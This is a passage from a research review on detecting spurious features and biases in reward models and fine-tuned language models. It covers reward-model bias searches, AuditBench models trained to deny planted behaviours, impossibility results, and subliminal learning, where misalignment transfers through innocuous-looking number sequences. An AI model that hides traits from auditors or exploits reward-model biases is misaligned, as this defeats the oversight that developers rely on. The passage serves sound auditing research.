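| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

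One sampled answer with a typing error led to the first hypothesis, that the reward model favored bad spelling. This was wrong, because adding errors lowered the reward, and the investigators found the real preference only by trying variations. Without these edits, a developer might have accepted the first hypothesis.

Another candidate, for questions about invented events, was a short quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern, so they tested an attribute they wrote themselves, specific but false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred answers with them only 15.6% of the time. The hypothesis confirmed by the search was therefore true but too narrow, and the researchers found the broader one themselves.

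Some of the ten may not be biases. One is suggesting that a believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which many people would consider good advice. The judge may also have unknown biases of its own, and *BiasScope* describes a search for these in language models used as judges. The edits can also change more than the attribute. Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three companies to reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

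They estimated what the search might miss by planting biases. They adjusted a reward model's scores to favour answers that open with words like "Sure", or contain section headers or lists, then added random noise. The proposer could still name the planted attribute when the noise was much stronger than the signal, but it did badly when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the attribute. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, which explains why the search needed several rounds of variations to find them. These recall rates are rough because each condition had only ten attempts.

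Two related papers add to the list of biases but do not give a comparable survival rate. *RewardExplainer* (2026) filtered candidate mechanisms with counterfactual edits and kept six. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these mechanisms improved their scores on two tests of bias, but the CivilComments experiments showed that repair can succeed without finding the main confound. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five reward models and discovered preferences for answer order and for the styles of particular language models. Known biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence were still present.

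### Searching the preference data

An investigator can also look for the bias in the data before anyone trains a reward model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. Each autoencoder had only 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a description. Movva and colleagues kept a description only if it also predicted the feature on new pairs. They then used regression to find which features predict people's choices when answer length is held constant.

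Movva and colleagues found 47 features that predicted the choices in five datasets. Three outside researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful, but these ratings don't test whether the features caused the choices, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the features affect people's judgements. Ravuru and Srivastava's search of RewardBench2 didn't test causation either, because it had no target model.

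One of the 47 looks very much like an accidental confound. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Reading the examples suggested that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers where it matters, but the paper raises this only as a risk and doesn't report a model that learned to do so.

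Movva and colleagues did test the consequences of another feature, refusal. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two answers, refusals won 31 points less often, and users often chose unsafe answers over correct refusals. They swapped the winning and losing answers in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark reached 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the swaps and 25% for random guessing. This confirms that the votes in those pairs affect what a reward model learns about safety, but the test did not cover the other 46 features.

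Movva and colleagues compared their sparse-feature method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to explain the preferences directly. The sparse-feature method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences, including the unsafe ones on LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI missed. This is better evidence that sparse features can uncover unknown factors than the biography experiment, where a list of pronouns would have revealed the confound. But the features come from an embedding model's representation of the data, not from inside a reward model. Wang and colleagues' first attempts to find sparse features that raise the reward undesirably were less fruitful than the search by editing answers.

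### How well planted behaviours stand in for accidents

A behaviour that experimenters plant is usually easier to find than a confound that a model picks up while learning its task. In AuditBench's conversation-trained models, half of the training examples demonstrate the behaviour and the other half are ordinary chat, so the behaviour is the main thing to learn. In the urgent-email dataset, a model can learn from real signs of urgency as well as from "Monday". Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely, and Minder and colleagues show that narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces in activation differences.

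The document-trained models are an even less realistic substitute, because they were trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour. Someone who fine-tunes a classifier on biased emails doesn't also train it on documents saying that it relies on Mondays. Making a document-trained model continue raw text can bring out something like those descriptions, and this tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models without KTO. The results on conversation-trained models are more relevant to accidental confounds, and the tools that read activations hardly helped on those models.

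Other differences make the audits harder than finding an accidental confound. The experimenters trained the models to deny their behaviour and withheld the training data, which a developer checking for confounds usually has. Reading a few dozen of AuditBench's training conversations would probably reveal most of the planted behaviours, just as reading the KTO data revealed the misplaced user messages. But some factors aren't visible in the data, such as the preference for cats that a model learned from sequences of numbers.

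AuditBench's success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often auditors would find accidental confounds, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. They are more useful for comparing tools, though the ranking depends on how the models learned their behaviour. The reward-model search is closer to the real problem because nobody chose the biases in advance. All ten biases it confirmed are attributes that a language model can add to an answer with a small edit. Wang and colleagues discouraged the search from proposing anything that would need a major rewrite, so it might never propose a diffuse factor such as malicious intent.

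## Whether a factor can be called spurious without labels

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy could call Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces a bias only because they had a judge that rated answers without them higher. The other methods depend on similar help, such as a class name or a person reading a list. There is a short argument that some such help is probably necessary.

### Two developers with the same data

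Two companies could train the same base model on the 900 filtered emails, in which every urgent email mentions Monday and no other email does. One company wants to detect urgency and the other wants to detect mentions of Monday, but both call their classes A and B.

1. The urgency rule and the Monday rule give the same label to every email, so no measure of fit to the labels favours either rule.
2. A search method receives the emails, the labels and the models. These are identical for the two companies, so the method gives both the same answer.
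3. Urgency is the intended task at one company and the confound at the other.
4. Whichever factor the method calls spurious, it is therefore wrong for one of them.

Under the first premise, the two rules fit the labels equally well, but the factors can still differ in other ways. For example, "Monday" is a single word, so a model may learn it sooner. A method can therefore find both factors and measure how they differ, but it can't tell from those differences which factor the developer wants.

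The second premise fails once someone names the classes. If class A is called "urgent", the two companies no longer provide the same input. The reader in the biography experiment needed this kind of information too. Writing one sentence that describes the task takes much less work than labeling every example for the bias, and it may be enough to decide whether a factor is spurious.

The conclusion also doesn't establish how often a method will be wrong. If nearly everyone who collects such emails cares about urgency, a method that always treats the single word as spurious will usually be right. The reliability of such rules of thumb is what matters in practice.

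### Defining spuriousness by correlation or invariance

We could try to avoid the third premise with a definition of "spurious" that doesn't mention anyone's intentions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose one for tasks that require understanding language. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries information about the label. With two labels, and features that are either present or absent, this means

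$$
p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=0.5\quad\text{for every feature } i
$$

All the information then lies in how the features combine. Any word that correlates with the label is spurious by definition, even "amazing" in film reviews, because a reviewer can use it sarcastically or after a negation.

Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a person drawing examples from a distribution that meets this condition. Whenever feature *i* appears with label 0, the person discards the example with probability *r*ᵢ. In the resulting dataset,

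$$
p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{1}{2-r_i}
$$

If *r*ᵢ is 8/9, this is 0.9, which matches the share of Monday emails that were urgent in the original 1,000. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share simply settles at 0.9. It does make small biases easier to detect. If a word appears in *n* examples and a share *p̂* of them have label 1, the test statistic is

$$
z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}
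$$

For a word with *p̂* = 0.55, *z* is 1 when *n* is 100 and 10 when *n* is 10,000, so a great many words will fail the test in a large dataset. On SNLI, Gardner and colleagues used a strict threshold that corrected for testing 28,000 words, and still found many significant words. The words most strongly associated with "neutral" were "for" and "to".

Given a single word as input, a fine-tuned model also assigned a label 8 to 15 points more probability if the word was strongly associated with that label than if it was weakly associated. This is only weak evidence that the model relies on such words, because a lone word paired with an empty sentence is unlike a normal input.

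Whether a task is a competency problem still depends on what the model is intended to do. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and consider it misleading only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares this definition with a causal one, under which a correlation is spurious if changing the feature would leave the correct label unchanged. He uses a toy grammar that generates sentences like "the pizza was delicious". Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive because the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense.

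The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. Then half the sentences containing "delicious" are positive, so the word has no correlation with the label. But replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment.

Eisenstein concludes that a feature must be correlated with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone is not enough. A list of every correlated feature would include both the confounds and many features that are part of the task, and he argues that only knowledge of the subject can separate them. Researchers already use such knowledge when they test whether a model relies on a feature. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), in an invariance test they change a property that an analyst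 "believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label.

Negation, the standard example of a confound in MNLI, is not spurious in this causal sense. Adding "not" to the second sentence of a pair often changes the correct label, so a good model has to respond to it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that language tasks have more features like this, on which the correct label partly depends, than features like "pizza". A model can still go wrong by giving such a feature too much weight or ignoring its context, but a change in its output when "not" is removed is not enough to show a fault.

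### What the impossibility theorems cover

A more modest goal would be to separate the data into its underlying factors and let a person reject the unwanted ones. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on this. If **z** is a vector of two or more independent factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**, even though each entry of *f*(**z**) depends on every entry of **z** almost everywhere.

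For example, if *a* and *b* are independent standard normal variables, so are

$$
\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}
$$

Either pair of factors could have produced the same observations. A method that uses only the observations can't determine which pair did, and if it separates the factors in one pair, it mixes those in the other.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data, but not methods that assume some structure. For instance, independent component analysis can recover the factors if they combine linearly and aren't normally distributed. Sparse autoencoders also rely on a structural assumption.

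The theorem also doesn't quite fit our problem. It assumes that the factors are independent, but a confound is correlated with the task. Locatello and colleagues do expect a similar result for dependent factors. The theorem also assumes that the method has no labels at all, while most methods for finding confounds use task labels.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Even a model that separated the factors perfectly would only produce a list of them, without showing which were unintended.

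Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, come closer to our problem because they allow task labels. They consider data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals, without a record of which environment each example came from. They call the direct causes of the label "invariant" and the other predictive features "spurious". They prove that, if the spurious features and the label have a non-zero joint probability, some other process generates the same data but has at least one of the spurious features as an invariant feature.

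Their example uses coloured images of handwritten digits, with these proportions:

| Features that match the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Either of two processes would produce this table. In the first, shape determines the label, with 25% of labels flipped at random, and colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label, with 15% flipped, and shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

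Shape and colour disagree in almost a third of these images, and counterexamples alone aren't enough to choose between them, because the labels are noisy and an image that breaks a rule may be a real counterexample or a labelling mistake. Counterexamples were enough in the original 1,000 emails because every label was correct and only the urgency rule fitted them all.

Lin and colleagues trained models on both versions, then tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Learning from Failure, like Just Train Twice, gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong.

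| Test accuracy | Shape determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Creager and colleagues' environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Training with recorded environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference repaired the model in one case and ruined it in the other, where the first model had mostly learned the intended feature.

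### Using extra information about each example

Recorded environments solved both versions, and Lin and colleagues show that weaker information can be enough. Their method uses an extra variable *Z*, such as the date or place of each example, to divide the data into environments. Let *H*(*Y* | *X*) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once *X* is known. For the invariant features *X*ᵥ, every division ρ based on *Z* must satisfy

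$$
H\big(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)\big)=H(Y\mid X_v)
$$

and for each spurious feature *X*ₛ there must be some division for which, with a fixed *C* > 0,

$$
H(Y\mid X_s)-H\big(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z)\big)\ge C
$$

Knowing the environment must help predict the label when only a spurious feature is known, but not when the invariant features are known. Under further technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to select exactly the invariant features.

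Suppose "Monday" was correlated with urgency only in March, when the company had a weekly deadline. Dividing the original emails by month would then expose the correlation. No division of the 900 filtered emails can help, because "Monday" predicts the label perfectly in all of them. Lin and colleagues also show that a division violates the condition on invariant features if it can depend freely on each example's label. They include Creager and colleagues' environment inference among the methods that divide data this way.

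On photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with one extra annotated variable to 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% when the experimenters used gender to define the environments. The method doesn't need gender labels, but someone must judge that the extra variables have no direct causal link with the label. That is debatable for high cheekbones, one of the seven, because a smile might well bring them out.

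### When the stronger feature is the task

Many methods instead assume that the shortcut is whichever feature the model learns more easily. The experiments with Spanish code and English prose, mentioned earlier, tested how predictable this is. The experimenters combined 37 features of text in pairs, including language, formality and lying. They trained a classifier on data where two features always went together, then tested it on texts where they came apart. They found that they could give each feature a strength *s*, like a chess rating, such that

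$$
\text{margin by which feature } a \text{ beats feature } b\;\approx\;s_a-s_b
$$

where the margin is measured in log-odds. For pairs left out when fitting the strengths, this predicted the winner 92.4% of the time for a fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model and 96.5% of the time for linear probes. So we can often predict which of two known features a model will use, even when the training labels fit both.

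Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, and language was among the strongest. When the experimenters paired lying with first-person writing, the classifier learned to detect the first person. A developer who wanted a lie detector would therefore be right to suspect the stronger feature, but the same suspicion would mislead a developer who wanted to tell Spanish from English, because language is the feature that classifier is supposed to use.

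Even decisive counterexamples don't always overcome a large difference in strength between two features. Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature, was enough for the classifier to get the remaining combination right in 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the difference was above about 12.7 units of log-odds.

The strengths for fine-tuned models and probes had a rank correlation of 0.63, so the lists from BEE's linear classifier may be only a moderate guide to what a fine-tuned model learns. In these informal experiments, a language model wrote the passages and the experimenters only spot-checked them, so small differences in the results may not be reliable.

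In film reviews, the strongest features, such as the word "terrible", are relevant to the task. The reviews may also contain a confound, such as the name of an actor who mostly appears in good films. Eisenstein uses actors as an example of something that correlates with sentiment but shouldn't affect the prediction. An actor's name is probably a much weaker cue than "terrible", so a method that treats the strongest feature as spurious would remove a relevant feature and leave the confound in place.

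### When the task is new to the model

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues decide which factor is spurious using their surprise assumption, that the base model has less to learn about the task than about the confound. This seems reasonable for malicious code, but it may not hold when people fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

Suppose a company invents a notation for its reports and fine-tunes a model on examples that use it and are all very polite. The base model already writes politely but gives the notation almost no probability. The notation would probably produce the larger gradients, and if the same change to the weights helped on every example, the notation could dominate the top singular direction. GRASP would then block the notation and leave the extra politeness alone. The theorem's surprise assumption fails here, so this case wouldn't contradict the theorem, but the spectrum could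 look the same as when the top direction is a confound.

### When the judge follows a different feature

A person or a language model can use the task description, which the two companies' data lacked. Fine-tuned models can also make some use of a stated intention. In the feature-strength experiments, naming the intended feature in the prompt moved most fine-tuned classifiers towards it, though it barely affected the probes.

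But a language model may follow a different feature from the one the instruction names. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting correct answers from a model without labels for the task. One method, contrast-consistent search, finds a direction in the model's activations that gives confident and opposite scores to "this claim is true" and "this claim is false". Another takes the direction along which the activations for such pairs differ most.

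They applied these methods, along with ordinary prompting, to political claims with separate labels for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels were uncorrelated, so they disagreed on many claims. Even when the model was prompted to judge factual correctness, the answers from almost every method matched political stance better. Only methods that combined many directions avoided this.

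The effect depended on which other feature was present. In maths problems, a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to a solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense changed it by less than 2.

These results come mainly from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was not trained to follow instructions, and the model was classifying claims, not deciding whether a feature belongs to a task. They are therefore poor evidence of how often GPT-4o makes mistakes when it filters UNMASK's patterns. But Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure can go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels. A judge that sorts by politics when asked about truth would still give consistent answers.

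### A trait that the data doesn't show

Asking someone to judge the factors also assumes that they can see them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where people can't. The researchers prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit a strict number format, then fine-tuned a "student" on the remaining sequences, starting from the same model as the teacher. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

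Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the trait. Language models prompted to look for it couldn't reliably detect it either. The student generally picked up the trait only if it shared a base model with the teacher. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. An audit of the data alone therefore couldn't determine whether such a dataset carries a confound, because that depends on which model someone trains on it.

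They also proved that if a student and teacher have the same initial weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. The theorem doesn't establish which of the teacher's traits will transfer, or how strongly after many steps.

Comparing the models can reveal a trait that reading the data can't, as it did for the cat-loving model in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Such a trait is usually easy to judge once found, since few developers want a model that writes numbers to love cats. But a developer who wanted to reproduce the teacher model's personality might count the same change as a success.

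However, the comparison has to use the right conditions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After LoRA training at rank 32, this rose to 50.4% with the training system prompt but only 12.9% with an empty one, so an auditor who left out the training prompt could easily have missed the preference. At rank 512, wolves appeared in 10.3% of answers, and with full fine-tuning the effect disappeared.

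The title's claim is too broad for closed models. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects when they fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method it uses there.

Nief and colleagues also found that, for weight updates below rank 64, the strongest singular component alone reproduced most of the effect, so GRASP's top direction would probably contain the trait. But the singular values did not drop sharply after the first, so a developer who followed Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' advice to require a clear gap might have discarded the right direction.
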